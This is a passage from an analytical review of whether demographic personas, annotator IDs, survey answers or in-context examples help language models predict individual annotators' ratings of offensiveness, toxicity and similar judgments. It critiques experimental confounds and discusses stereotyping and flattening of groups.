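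Political affiliation is also an unusual demographic category. People choose a party partly because they agree with it, so "strong Republican" already summarises some of their opinions, while "aged 40 to 44" does not. Affiliation's success at predicting answers to political questions is therefore weak evidence that age, gender, race and education will predict how someone rates a rude comment.

### Whether the prompts improve predictions

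A language model might fail to use the information that the categories contain. Hu and Collier tested this with the American National Election Studies, the survey behind the voting figure. They prompted models with two sets of details about each of 600 respondents and had them predict the answers to 21 questions. The better a regression could predict answers from those details, the better the models could too. One of the best models, Tulu-2-dpo-70b, explained 81% of the variance that a regression trained on real answers could explain. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variance in the answers, the models often explained none of it. So a large model can use a strong relation between a category and an opinion without training on the respondents, but in most annotation data the relation is too weak to use.

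Results on annotation data fit this explanation. Hu and Collier drew 600 labels from each of four datasets and ran six large models with and without the annotator's details. Adding the details slightly increased the average error of GPT-4, the best of the six, on all three datasets that used rating scales, for instance from 0.87 to 0.90 on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings. GPT-4 improved only on the irony dataset, where its F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.58.

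Some weaker models improved far more. On one set of toxicity ratings, Llama-2-70b's error fell from 1.70 to 0.91. But the annotators' details explained only about 3% of the variance in that sample, far too little to account for that improvement. The extra text probably pushed the model away from a poor default, such as rating everything too high. So an improvement after adding a persona doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the person.

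Beck and colleagues provide more evidence of this. They tested 17 models on seven datasets, with 1,000 texts from each. Only two of the datasets recorded who the annotators were, so for the other five they used profiles from Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data. They ran each text with five profiles and took the majority answer. On a set of news comments labelled for toxicity, this raised the accuracy of InstructGPT from 76% to 79% and that of OPT-IML, another large model, from 58% to 64%. The profiles belonged to people who had not labelled those comments, so the gain can't come from information about the annotators. It may have come simply from taking a vote over five slightly different prompts.

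On the two datasets with real profiles, the same models got between one and four percentage points better at predicting individual labels, but were still wrong more than half the time. In extreme cases a profile changed more than 80% of a model's predictions, but models that changed their answers more did not improve more. Paraphrasing the instruction alone could change up to 35% of the answers. Hu and Collier found much smaller effects when they reordered or paraphrased the profile itself, so models may be more sensitive to how the instruction is worded than to how the profile is written.

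One way to control for these side effects is to use a placebo, a personal detail that should have no bearing on the judgment, such as living in house number 5. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* compares demographic prompts with placebo prompts and reports notable influences of gender, race and age on the politeness and offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN. This is evidence that models respond to the content of a persona, but it doesn't show whether the response brings their ratings closer to a particular annotator's.

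Most of the models in these experiments are now several years old, but newer tests have given similar results:

- Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, compared two models with more than 70,000 answers from US respondents to the World Values Survey. Personas made no clear improvement overall and in many cases made the predictions significantly worse.
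- Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the available categories on five tasks, using five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. On politeness, four of the five did best with no demographics at all. On toxicity, four of the five improved with a well-chosen set of one to three details, often including whether the annotator was LGBTQ. Giving all eight details was never the best choice. That comparison somewhat favours short prompts, because there are 28 possible pairs from which to pick a winner and only one full set.
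- Wang and colleagues prompted nine models with up to 122 billion parameters, including two commercial ones, GPT-4o-mini and Haiku 4.5. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive labels, was 58.7% without demographics, 58.9% with them, and 58.8% when the model also reasoned about how they might matter.

None of these three studies tested the most capable commercial models of 2026 on individual labels. A better model might extract more information from a demographic description, but the share of variance that demographics explain limits how much it can extract. Orlikowski and colleagues found that even models trained with demographic details learned little about how demographics relate to labels.

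Wang and colleagues found clearer gains when they averaged the predictions for each text. With demographic reasoning, the mean squared error for the share of all annotators who found a text offensive fell from 0.191 to 0.128. They attribute this to small demographic effects that become visible once individual differences cancel out. But part of the gain may arise because personas make the model's answers vary, which could improve the estimate even if the model assigned those answers to the wrong people. A model that sees only the text has no basis for answering differently for different annotators, and a unanimous yes or no is a poor estimate when annotators disagree.

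### Which groups the prompts represent better or worse

A small average effect can hide opposite effects on different groups. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, looked for such opposite effects in 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The data were ratings by 971 people of the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets. For each text, they used Wasserstein distance to compare the model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings that members of a group gave. They then checked whether naming the group in the prompt reduced the distance. This tests predictions about groups, which should be easier for a demographic prompt than predicting one person's ratings.

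Naming the group helped ten of the eleven base models, which have only learned to continue text. The other twelve models were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them further to follow requests. Of these, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse.

In the instruction-tuned models, mentioning a white person or a man in the prompt brought predictions closer to that group's ratings, while mentioning a Black person, an Asian person or a woman moved them further away. This increase in distance occurred mostly in offensiveness ratings and was largest for Black women, at about a third of a point on the five-point scale. Larger models predicted ratings better overall, but demographic details helped them no more than they helped smaller models.

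The table shows why by comparing how far each group's average rating was from the average of all annotators with how far the instruction-tuned models' ratings moved when the prompt named the group. Both distances are in points on the five-point scale, converted from Occhipinti and colleagues' figures.

| Group and task | Real difference | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.21 | +0.32 |
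| White annotators, offensiveness | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.11 | +0.12 |

The models' predictions overstated the difference for Black annotators, showed a difference for women that the data didn't contain, and moved in the wrong direction for Asian annotators' politeness ratings. Their baseline offensiveness ratings also tended to be too high, so even a shift in the right direction could move them further from the group's ratings. Their baseline politeness ratings were too low, so raising them helped almost regardless of which group the prompt named. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the politeness prediction in the direction the group actually differed. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompts activate stereotypes. The offensiveness results are good evidence for this, because putting "woman" in the prompt raised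 the models' ratings even though women in this data weren't more easily offended.

### Flattening

A persona prompt can also misrepresent how much the members of a group differ from each other. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, call this flattening. They argued on theoretical grounds that language models are likely to flatten groups, then showed that four models did, through studies with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities.

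One comment in Occhipinti and colleagues' data complains, with some swearing, about men who pass laws on what women can do with their bodies. Four women rated its offensiveness 1, 1, 3 and 5. When the prompt described a woman, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters put 84% of its probability on 1 and almost none on 5. A researcher who sampled a hundred simulated women from this model would get nearly unanimous ratings, with almost none matching the woman who chose 5.

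Predictions based on demographic categories unavoidably vary less than real ratings. The best predictions are group averages, and if the categories explain 10% of the variance, the standard deviation of those averages is only about a third of that of the real ratings. This is harmless if everyone understands the predictions as averages, but it is misleading when a model presents an average, or the most common answer, as what nearly all members of the group would choose. Instruction tuning makes this more likely because it concentrates probability on fewer ratings. On a scale from 0 (all the probability on one rating) to 1 (an even spread over all five), Occhipinti and colleagues' base models averaged 0.92 and the instruction-tuned ones 0.27.

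The most recent measurements come from surveys. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real US respondents. The standard deviation of Qwen3.8-27B's answers within a party was 83% to 91% of the human figure, depending on the survey. For the much more capable GPT-6.1-Sol, it was 41%. GPT-6.1-Sol also more than doubled the gap between Democrats and Republicans. It was tested on only one of the three surveys, and it answered all of a persona's questions together, which may have made its answers more consistent. Still, these results give no sign that flattening goes away as models improve.

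*When Synthetic Users Fail* presents its results as evidence against flattening, because the models exaggerated the differences between groups. On gender roles, political views explained 60% to 69% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with about 10% among real people. But a model can do both, since flattening reduces the spread within groups and exaggeration increases the distance between them. Both raise the share of variance that the category explains. If a party label explained 10% of the variance among real people, the two distortions that Bang and colleagues measured in GPT-6.1-Sol would together raise that share to about 77%.

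Researchers can restore the variety by sampling more randomly, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, or adding an invented life story. Bang and colleagues found that these remedies mostly made each persona inconsistent. On Qwen, a persona's two answers to the same question agreed far less than real people's answers ten days apart. Their own method gives each persona lasting traits, such as an interest in politics or a departure from the party line on taxes. This produces a more realistic population, but the software draws the traits at random. It could make two simulated women differ as much as Ruth and Dana do, but it couldn't predict which of the two real women objects to swearing.

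### Recruiting annotators and checking for unequal performance

Researchers still need demographic categories when they decide whose labels to collect. A model of individuals can only learn patterns that occur among its annotators, and a pool without older people or Black people may lack judgments that are common elsewhere. POPQUORN's matched samples guard against such gaps. Recruiting by category can capture disagreements within each group and doesn't assume that the group's members agree. Simulated members don't reproduce those disagreements reliably, so Occhipinti and colleagues warn against using demographic prompts instead of recruiting people from the groups of interest.

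The other use of demographic data is to check whether a model works equally well for everyone. With no demographic information in the prompt, Occhipinti and colleagues' models matched the ratings of white annotators better than those of Black annotators, by an average of 0.19 points for the instruction-tuned models and 0.36 for the base models. All the models also did best on people with college degrees. Finding such differences requires a record of annotators' race and education, even if the model predicts individuals from their past labels and never receives a demographic category. Gordon and colleagues, for instance, could compare the errors for Black and Asian annotators only because their data included race.

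Such a check has to separate the effect of the annotators from the effect of the texts. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports that the difficulty of a text, measured by how much people disagree about it, predicts a model's agreement with annotators much better than their demographics do. If one group labeled more of the difficult texts, the model would appear to represent that group's judgments less well. Comparing groups on the same texts avoids this, but it requires several members of each group to label every text. Occhipinti and colleagues examined no more than two of their four categories at a time, because all four together allow 144 combinations, with fewer than seven annotators per combination on average.

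## If a trained model gets both demographics and identity, which does the work?

A language model that is given a demographic persona but not trained on annotators' labels can rely only on its prior associations with the group. Training on those labels lets it learn how demographic categories relate to judgments in that dataset. If it can tell which annotator gave each label, it can also learn how particular people tend to judge. Several experiments have tried to separate these two kinds of learning, but their results conflict.

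### Real groups and shuffled groups

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) added a layer for each demographic group to Davani and colleagues' model, which has a shared text encoder and a separate head for each annotator. The new layers sit between the encoder and the heads. If the groups are based on gender, a comment that Dana rated passes through the encoder, then the women's layer, then Dana's own head. Every woman's labels train the women's layer, so in principle it can learn how women tend to react, and Dana's head only has to learn how she differs from other women.

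They compared this model with one that had no group layers and one that assigned annotators to random groups of the same sizes. The random-group model has as many parameters as the one with real groups. If real groups improve on the model without group layers but do no better than random groups, the improvement comes from the added parameters rather than from demographics.

Orlikowski and colleagues tested gender, age, education and sexual orientation one at a time. They used 111,780 of Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, given by 5,002 people and reduced to toxic or not toxic. The table gives macro-average F1 for some of the groups.

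| Annotators | No group layers | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 65.2 |

None of the differences was statistically significant for any group, and for most groups the shuffled version had the highest average.

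This null result is narrower than it may look. All three models had a head for each annotator, so the experiment tests whether demographics add anything once the model can already identify the person. (Gordon and colleagues tested the reverse, adding IDs to a model that already had the groups, and saw a large gain.) There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from the group layers. Both the group layer and the head are linear, so

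head · (group layer × text vector) = (head × group layer) · text vector

and a head alone could compute anything that the two compute together. The group layer can only make a good head easier to find.

Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that single categories are coarse. The relationship between gender and judgments may depend on a person's education, and a model that receives only gender can't learn this.

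### Five tasks and four inputs

Two years later, in *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues gave a model all of a person's demographic categories at once. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people gave 147,297 labels to 21,632 texts. The tasks were to judge the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. All five datasets record age, gender, race and education.

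The model was Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave it an output layer that chooses among the possible ratings, then fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves most of the original weights alone. They trained four versions for each task, which received

- the text alone;
- the text and the four categories;
- the text and an annotator ID;
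- the text, the ID and the categories.

They trained every version 30 times with different random seeds because fine-tuning the same model twice can give slightly different scores. With 30 runs, they could detect small but consistent differences between inputs.

On the instance split, which tests on new texts but with annotators seen in training, adding the categories improved macro-average F1 slightly on all five tasks. Adding the ID instead improved it much more. Adding both scored about the same as adding only the ID, so the categories contributed nothing beyond the ID. The inputs ranked in the same order in a smaller check with another model, Mistral 7B, on two of the tasks with ten seeds.

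The annotator ID worked even though most annotators had supplied few labels. Based on Orlikowski and colleagues' training-set counts, the average annotator had 29 to 35 labels on four of the tasks and 244 on the safety task.

On the annotator split, none of the added information made a noticeable difference. This is unsurprising for IDs, since the model had never seen those of the new annotators. It is more surprising for the demographic categories, because they had helped on the instance split and new annotators share them with people in the training data.

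### How a demographic profile becomes an ID

Grace, a third invented annotator, is a Black woman in her seventies with a graduate degree. Nobody else in the dataset has that combination, so every label that follows her demographic line in training is hers. The model can learn that this line goes with, say, harsh ratings for sarcasm, which will improve its predictions for Grace on new texts without teaching it anything about older Black women in general. Ruth and Dana share a demographic line, but Ruth rates a joke 1 and Dana rates the same joke 4, so the model can learn only their average.

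The model might therefore have used the categories in either of two ways, and these lead to different expectations about who benefits.

| Test annotators | If the categories predict judgments | If the categories identify people |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training, unique combination | Gain | Gain |
| Seen in training, common combination | Gain | Little or no gain |
| Not seen in training | Gain | No gain |

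The result for the bottom row came from the annotator split. For the middle row, Orlikowski and colleagues went back to the instance split and separately scored people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data and people with one of the most frequent combinations (the top five for most tasks, the top three for safety and only the top one for sentiment, which 86 people shared). Adding categories helped most for people with unique combinations. It brought no consistent or substantial gain for people with frequent combinations, although the model had far more labels to learn from for each of those combinations.

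How much can categories help merely by identifying people? Suppose each annotator has a stable tendency, such as general strictness, that has nothing to do with demographics. If k people share a combination, the model can learn the average of their k tendencies, and the variance of that average is 1/k of the variance of a single person's tendency. So a unique combination captures all of a person's tendency, a combination shared by two people captures half on average, and one shared by 86 people captures about 1%. Each combination contributes k × 1/k = 1 to the total over all annotators, which gives

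share captured ≈ number of combinations / number of annotators

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) counted the combinations in several of these datasets. The combinations included occupation for the two POPQUORN tasks, and political affiliation and LGBTQ status for toxicity.

| Dataset | Annotators | Combinations | Share captured |
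|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (DICES-350) | 123 | 48 | 39% |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | 262 | 177 | 68% |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | 506 | 293 | 58% |
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | 17,172 | 2,523 | 15% |

These are upper limits, since a real model has too few labels to learn each tendency exactly. They show that on an instance split, categories unrelated to people's judgments could still look useful. Adding categories makes this worse because it splits the annotators into smaller groups.

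The evidence for this explanation is good, but two doubts remain. One, raised by Orlikowski and colleagues, is that people with rare demographic combinations may have had unusual experiences that shape how they label. The annotator split can't rule this out, because when the only person with a combination is in the test set, the model can't learn from training what that combination means. Testing the idea would require several people with each rare combination.

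The test may also have been too small to detect an effect. The annotator split tested the model on 53 people for intimacy, 53 for offensiveness and 25 for safety. The 30 seeds show how much the scores vary between training runs, but not how much they would vary with a different group of people. Hu and Collier's regressions imply that demographics would reduce the typical error on the offensiveness ratings by only about 1.5%, which could easily go undetected in a test this size. The result therefore shows that the model learned no relation strong enough to be useful for new people, but it doesn't rule out that a relation exists.

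Orlikowski and colleagues also tested whether the extra information helps on texts that people disagree about. They divided the test texts in the instance split at the median level of disagreement and used Wasserstein distance to compare the predicted spread of ratings for each text with the actual spread. On the half with more agreement, the choice of input hardly mattered, as one would expect if the text alone determines the ratings. On the other half, the categories brought the predictions somewhat closer to the actual spread, and the IDs brought them closest. On every task except offensiveness, the models with IDs did almost as well on the half with more disagreement as on the half with less.

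### When an ID did worse than the text alone

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, report almost the opposite result. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text encoder similar to BERT, to predict individual ratings in Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data. The demographic information was a sentence about "the reader" that gave their age, race, gender, education, politics, religion, parenthood and LGBTQ status. Another sentence gave the reader's answers to a short survey about which kinds of site they use, whether they have seen or been targeted by toxic comments, whether they think such comments are a problem, and whether technology is good for people. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 4.

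| Information added to the comment | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and ID | 0.85 |
| Demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Here the ID increased the error whenever the researchers added it. Their copy of the data had no annotator IDs, so they assigned one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one person. A model that has read all the answers therefore gains no information from the ID, yet adding it raised the error from 0.69 to 0.74. The increase must come from a difficulty in training, which probably also explains why the ID did worse than the text alone. Fleisig and colleagues similarly suggest that a language model is better suited to meaningful text than to arbitrary codes.

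Other results support their suggestion. Gordon and colleagues stored each annotator as a learned vector and reduced the error to 0.61 on the same dataset, so identity is informative there if the model can use it. Deng and colleagues found that writing the ID as a string usually lowered BERT's accuracy. The string did work for Llama 3 8B, which has about 65 times as many parameters as Fleisig and colleagues' encoder and had more labels per person to learn from. Fleisig and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that small encoders learn badly from codes in the text, but poor evidence that an annotator's identity doesn't help.

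The contribution of their demographic and survey sentences is harder to determine. The researchers held out comments rather than people, and the two sentences together identify nearly everyone, so identification could account for much of the best result, an error of 0.69. This is less of a concern for another of their models, which received only the person's race, their opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem, and the types of social media they use. Its error was 0.79. An average of 31 people shared each combination of answers, so identification could capture only about 3% of people's stable tendencies.

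That gain therefore looks real, but two of the three answers aren't demographic. Adding only race left the error at 0.88, the same as with the text alone. Adding only gender or only education raised it to 1.0. An irrelevant sentence shouldn't raise the error by 0.12, so the training was probably unstable, and differences of about 0.1 between these models may not be reliable.

### Past labels, survey answers and guessed demographics

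*Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) uses the same data to compare demographics and survey answers with some of the annotator's past ratings as predictors. One method uses an OpenAI embedding model to turn all the information and the comment into a single vector, then trains a small network to predict the rating from it. Another puts the same information in a prompt for an existing language model, such as Mistral, without training it.

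| Information added to the comment | Mistral, prompt only | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Survey answers | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Past ratings | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Past ratings and demographics | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Past ratings and survey answers | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Past ratings, survey answers and guessed demographics | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Past ratings, survey answers and true demographics | 0.69 | 0.61 |

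Jaggi and colleagues don't discuss it, but the prompted model can't have memorised which profile belongs to whom, because its weights never change. Its improvements must therefore come from what the information means. Demographics reduced Mistral's error by 0.02 and survey answers reduced it by 0.05. With GPT-3.5, the reductions were 0.02 and 0.06. So the survey answers help predict how someone rates toxicity, and they help more than the demographic categories.

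Jaggi and colleagues tested two prompted models and two trained networks. In all four, adding demographics to an annotator's past ratings increased the error by 0.02 to 0.03. When the models also had the annotator's survey answers, adding true demographics reduced the error by only 0.01 in three of them and by 0.08 in the fourth, the network in the table.

The guessed demographics help to interpret that exception. Jaggi and colleagues had a separate model guess each person's categories from their other answers, then used the guesses in place of the truth. These guesses can't add information, because they are computed from answers the network already has. Many were also wrong. The guesses about LGBTQ status were right 38% of the time, while always choosing the most common answer would have been right 81% of the time. Even so, the guesses reduced the network's error from 0.69 to 0.66, so part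 of the apparent benefit of demographics in this network must come from the way it trains. The rest could be a real demographic effect, or the true categories could make each annotator's description easier to recognise, since the annotators' other ratings were in the training data. Jaggi and colleagues didn't give this network an ID, which would have helped to distinguish these two explanations. They did learn a vector for each annotator in a different model, built on RoBERTa, but that model was not significantly more accurate than their RoBERTa baseline.

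They conclude that demographics add little to what survey answers already provide. I would say this of only three of the four models, but other work also finds that attitudes are more informative than demographic categories. *Who and What?* (2026) looked for annotator characteristics that predict toxicity ratings in each of three divisions of the data. Only two did so on their own: whether the person was fine with seeing the post and whether they thought a site should remove it. But both questions are about the post being rated, so asking them is close to asking for the rating.

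### Richer combinations of categories

Zhang and Çöltekin make the strongest claim for demographics in a trained model. Their network receives a vector built from a person's education, political ideology, age, gender, race, sexuality and a few other details. It reached an F1 of 0.725 on hate speech and 0.645 on toxicity, compared with 0.608 and 0.543 for a model with a separate head for each annotator. They conclude that combinations of many categories explain a substantial part of the variation between annotators, and that earlier researchers missed this because they looked at one category at a time.

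Their comparison with a text-only model depends heavily on the text encoder. The main results use Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT that produces one vector for a whole sentence. An appendix repeats the experiment with ordinary BERT and RoBERTa.

| Encoder | Hate speech: text only | Hate speech: with categories | Toxicity: text only | Toxicity: with categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
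| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

With BERT or RoBERTa, the gain on hate speech shrinks from 31 points to about one, which is less than the variation between training runs. A gain of three to four points remains on toxicity, but part of it may come from the training labels rather than the categories, because the text-only model was trained on majority labels and the model with categories was trained on individual ones.

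Zhang and Çöltekin calculate F1 for the "hateful" or "toxic" label only, so a model can raise its score by choosing that label more often. Based on the label counts in their test sets, a model that called every text hateful would score 0.60, and one that called every text toxic would score 0.62. The separate heads score 0.608 and 0.543, so they are a weak baseline. But the models with categories also do better in the paper's plots of results that don't depend on how readily a model assigns the label, at least with Sentence-BERT.

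The model could have used the combinations of categories as IDs. Each person had about eight categories, so many people probably had a unique combination. Zhang and Çöltekin also divided their data by text, so the same people could appear in training and testing. The hate-speech data has 2,316 annotators, with 2,315 in the training set and 2,263 in the test set, so the model had trained on all but one of the test annotators. For toxicity, the same calculation gives 1,765 of the 2,656 test annotators, or about two thirds. Zhang and Çöltekin report no test on held-out annotators, but they could easily run one by scoring the roughly 890 new people in the toxicity test set separately.

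The paper also presents evidence from the vectors that the network learned. In the hate-speech data, among the 50 annotators whose vectors were closest to a given person's, 63% had the same level of education as that person, compared with 24% expected by chance. The paper takes this as a sign that education is strongly associated with people's judgments. But the network computes each vector from the person's categories, so people with the same education would tend to have similar vectors even before training. A fair comparison would use a network trained on shuffled categories.

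Zhang and Çöltekin also attribute the 2023 null result to too little training data for each annotator's head. Orlikowski and colleagues' annotators gave about 22 labels each, and cross-validation left about 17 of them for training. The objection is reasonable, because if the heads were too noisy to use what the group layers passed to them, real and shuffled groups would look equally useless even if demographics did help. It doesn't apply to the 2025 experiment, which had one shared output layer and used combinations of four categories. But that experiment left out politics and religion, which are closer to opinions than age or gender is.

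Xu and colleagues argue that the model's design also matters. Their network contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that selects two or three of them for each prediction based on the text, a vector for the annotator and vectors for the annotator's demographic groups. On toxicity, this network had a lower error than five other kinds of model in every demographic group, and it also did well on offensiveness. The network always received both identity and demographics, so the comparison doesn't show which of them its predictions relied on. The overlap between training and test annotators was about 90% for offensiveness and politeness but only 40% for toxicity, so the strong result on toxicity is harder to attribute solely to recognizing individual annotators.

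### The experiment that would decide it

Cai and Zafarani's *When Does Demographic Information Help?* comes closest to a decisive test so far. They held out both comments and annotators in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which is also the source of Zhang and Çöltekin's hate-speech data, but only comments in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings.

The measure is the change in AUC when a model receives demographics. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen hateful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gets 50% and a perfect model gets 100%. The "gated" models in the table predict from the text and let demographics adjust that prediction mainly where it is uncertain.

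| Model | Hate speech, new annotators | Offensiveness, known annotators |
|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | +0.15 | +2.39 |
| BERTweet, gated | +0.32 | +4.16 |
| ToxDect-RoBERTa | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| ToxDect-RoBERTa, gated | +0.16 | +2.27 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.49 | +2.43 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.60 | +7.53 |

None of these trained models gained more than 0.6 points when the annotators were new, while most gained between two and eight when the annotators had appeared in training. We would expect this if the categories mostly identify people. Cai and Zafarani also prompted three models without training them. One gained 1.8 points on hate speech, but the other two lost accuracy there, and all three did worse on offensiveness. The two datasets also differ in other ways. POPQUORN provided only 1,050 training comments, chosen to include many that people disagree about, which weakens the text-only model and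 leaves more room for improvement. But Orlikowski and colleagues held out annotators in the same POPQUORN data and found a negligible gain, so differences between the datasets probably don't explain the whole gap.

Cai and Zafarani also found signs of a small demographic effect. When the hate-speech data was split so that annotators disagreed little in the training set and a lot in the test set, real demographics raised AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while shuffled demographics left it at 64.5. They then took pairs of annotators who had given the same comment opposite labels, and checked whether the model gave a higher score for the one who had found it hateful. The model did better on this test too with real demographics than with shuffled ones. They were looking for conditions in which demographics help, and this split was one of them, so the 1.3-point gain is what demographics can add in favourable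 conditions, not what they add on average.

A decisive experiment would make all these comparisons in one dataset. Researchers would recruit perhaps 20 or more people for each of several dozen demographic combinations, including rare ones, and have everyone label the same texts. Some texts should be about the annotators' own groups, where demographic effects ought to be strongest. Xu and Jurgens note that demographics don't consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are, so such a task would be a useful control.

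The researchers would then train the same model on the text alone and with each of these additions:

1. the person's real categories, including politics and religion;
2. another person's full set of categories, assigned once and kept throughout;
3. an annotator ID;
4. the ID and the real categories together.

The borrowed categories are the important control. They identify people exactly as well as the real ones do, because the same combinations occur equally often, but they are unrelated to anyone's actual background. The researchers would test each model on new texts, once with labels from annotators seen in training and once with labels from people who were absent from it. They should calculate uncertainty by resampling people as well as training runs.

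If Orlikowski and colleagues are right, real and borrowed categories will improve predictions about equally for known annotators, neither will help noticeably with new ones, and real categories will add nothing when the model already has the annotator's ID. If Zhang and Çöltekin are right, real categories will help more than borrowed ones for both known and new annotators, even among people who share their combination of categories with many others.

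## Can a language model imitate an annotator from examples in its prompt?

With in-context examples, the model has to use an annotator's past labels in its prompt to infer how that person would label a new item. When the annotator gives more labels, the researcher can simply add them to the prompt.

A prompt for Dana, the invented annotator who objects to swearing more than to stereotypes, might look like this, with the actual comments in place of the descriptions:

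> Predict how offensive this person finds each comment, from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive).
>
> Comment: [a joke between friends, full of swear words] Rating: 4
>
> Comment: [a complaint about a late train, with swearing] Rating: 4
>
> Comment: [a polite claim that women cannot drive] Rating: 2
>
> Comment: [a calm remark that immigrants are lazy] Rating:

A language model assigns a probability to every word or symbol that could come next. The researcher takes the probabilities of the five ratings and rescales them so that they add up to 1. Suppose this gives 30% for a rating of 1, 15% for 2, 20% for 3, 25% for 4 and 10% for 5. The best single prediction is 1, the most probable rating, if the measure is the error rate. If the measure is the absolute distance from the annotator's actual rating, the best prediction is the median, 3, which would miss by 1.2 points on average,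 compared with 1.7 points for a prediction of 1.

### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

LeWiDi-2025 pitted this method against trained classifiers on four datasets.

| Task | Possible labels | Annotators | Average training labels per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony of replies to social-media posts, in nine languages | Yes or no | 506 | 120 |
| Sarcasm of replies in imagined conversations | 1 to 6 | 872 | 29 |
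| Whether two questions are paraphrases | −5 to 5 | 4 | 400 |
| Whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, or neither | One or more of three | 4 | about 360 |

Nine teams entered the track for predicting individual labels. The organisers ranked the systems on each dataset, treating those without a statistically significant difference as tied, and averaged the ranks. The two leading systems, Opt-ICL (average rank 1.5) and DeMeVa (2), both put an annotator's past labels in a language model's prompt. The next two, twinhter (3.25) and McMaster (3.75), trained small BERT-type text encoders. A baseline that always chose the most frequent label came fifth, ahead of the other five teams, although three of those had skipped at least one dataset and received a random guesser's score for it.

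Lower scores are better in the next table. The irony and inference scores are error rates. The sarcasm and paraphrase scores are normalised absolute distances, so a score of 0.156 on the six-point sarcasm scale means that predictions miss by about 0.8 points on average.

| System | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.300 | 0.172 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
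| twinhter | 0.319 | 0.228 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| McMaster | 0.311 | 0.213 | 0.199 | 0.343 |
| Most frequent label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

Opt-ICL's score, where lower is better, was two thirds below the baseline's on paraphrases and about a third below on sarcasm, but less than a tenth below on irony. It was still the only system that significantly beat the baseline on irony.

Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that every annotator in the test data had also appeared in training. The competition therefore split the data by instance, and its results don't show how well the trained systems would handle new annotators. This matters less for DeMeVa, which used language models without further training, so their only information about each annotator came from the prompt.

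### Training a model to use the examples

Sorensen and Choi built the winning system from Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight language model from Google (*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025). The system works in three steps.

1. They trained the model on more than 40 datasets in which people's answers vary or the outcome is random or uncertain. Each training text consists of a task description and a shuffled series of inputs and outputs. The loss counts only the outputs, so the model learns to predict answers and not to write new questions.
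2. They trained it further on the competition dataset in question, with each training text containing labels from only one annotator.
3. To predict a label, they filled a prompt of up to 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the annotator's demographic details and randomly chosen past labels, then added the new item.

The second step teaches the model how to learn about a person from examples. If a training text contains ten of Dana's ratings, the model must predict the first with no examples, but it can use the first nine to predict the tenth. It can lower its loss on the tenth by learning to use the other nine better. Machine-learning researchers call this meta-learning. The model can apply the skill to any annotator whose labels are in the prompt.

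The prompts contained an average of 16 past labels for irony, 29 for sarcasm, 35 for paraphrase and 29 for inference. Sorensen and Choi then removed parts of the system to see what each part contributed.

| Version | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| No demographics | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
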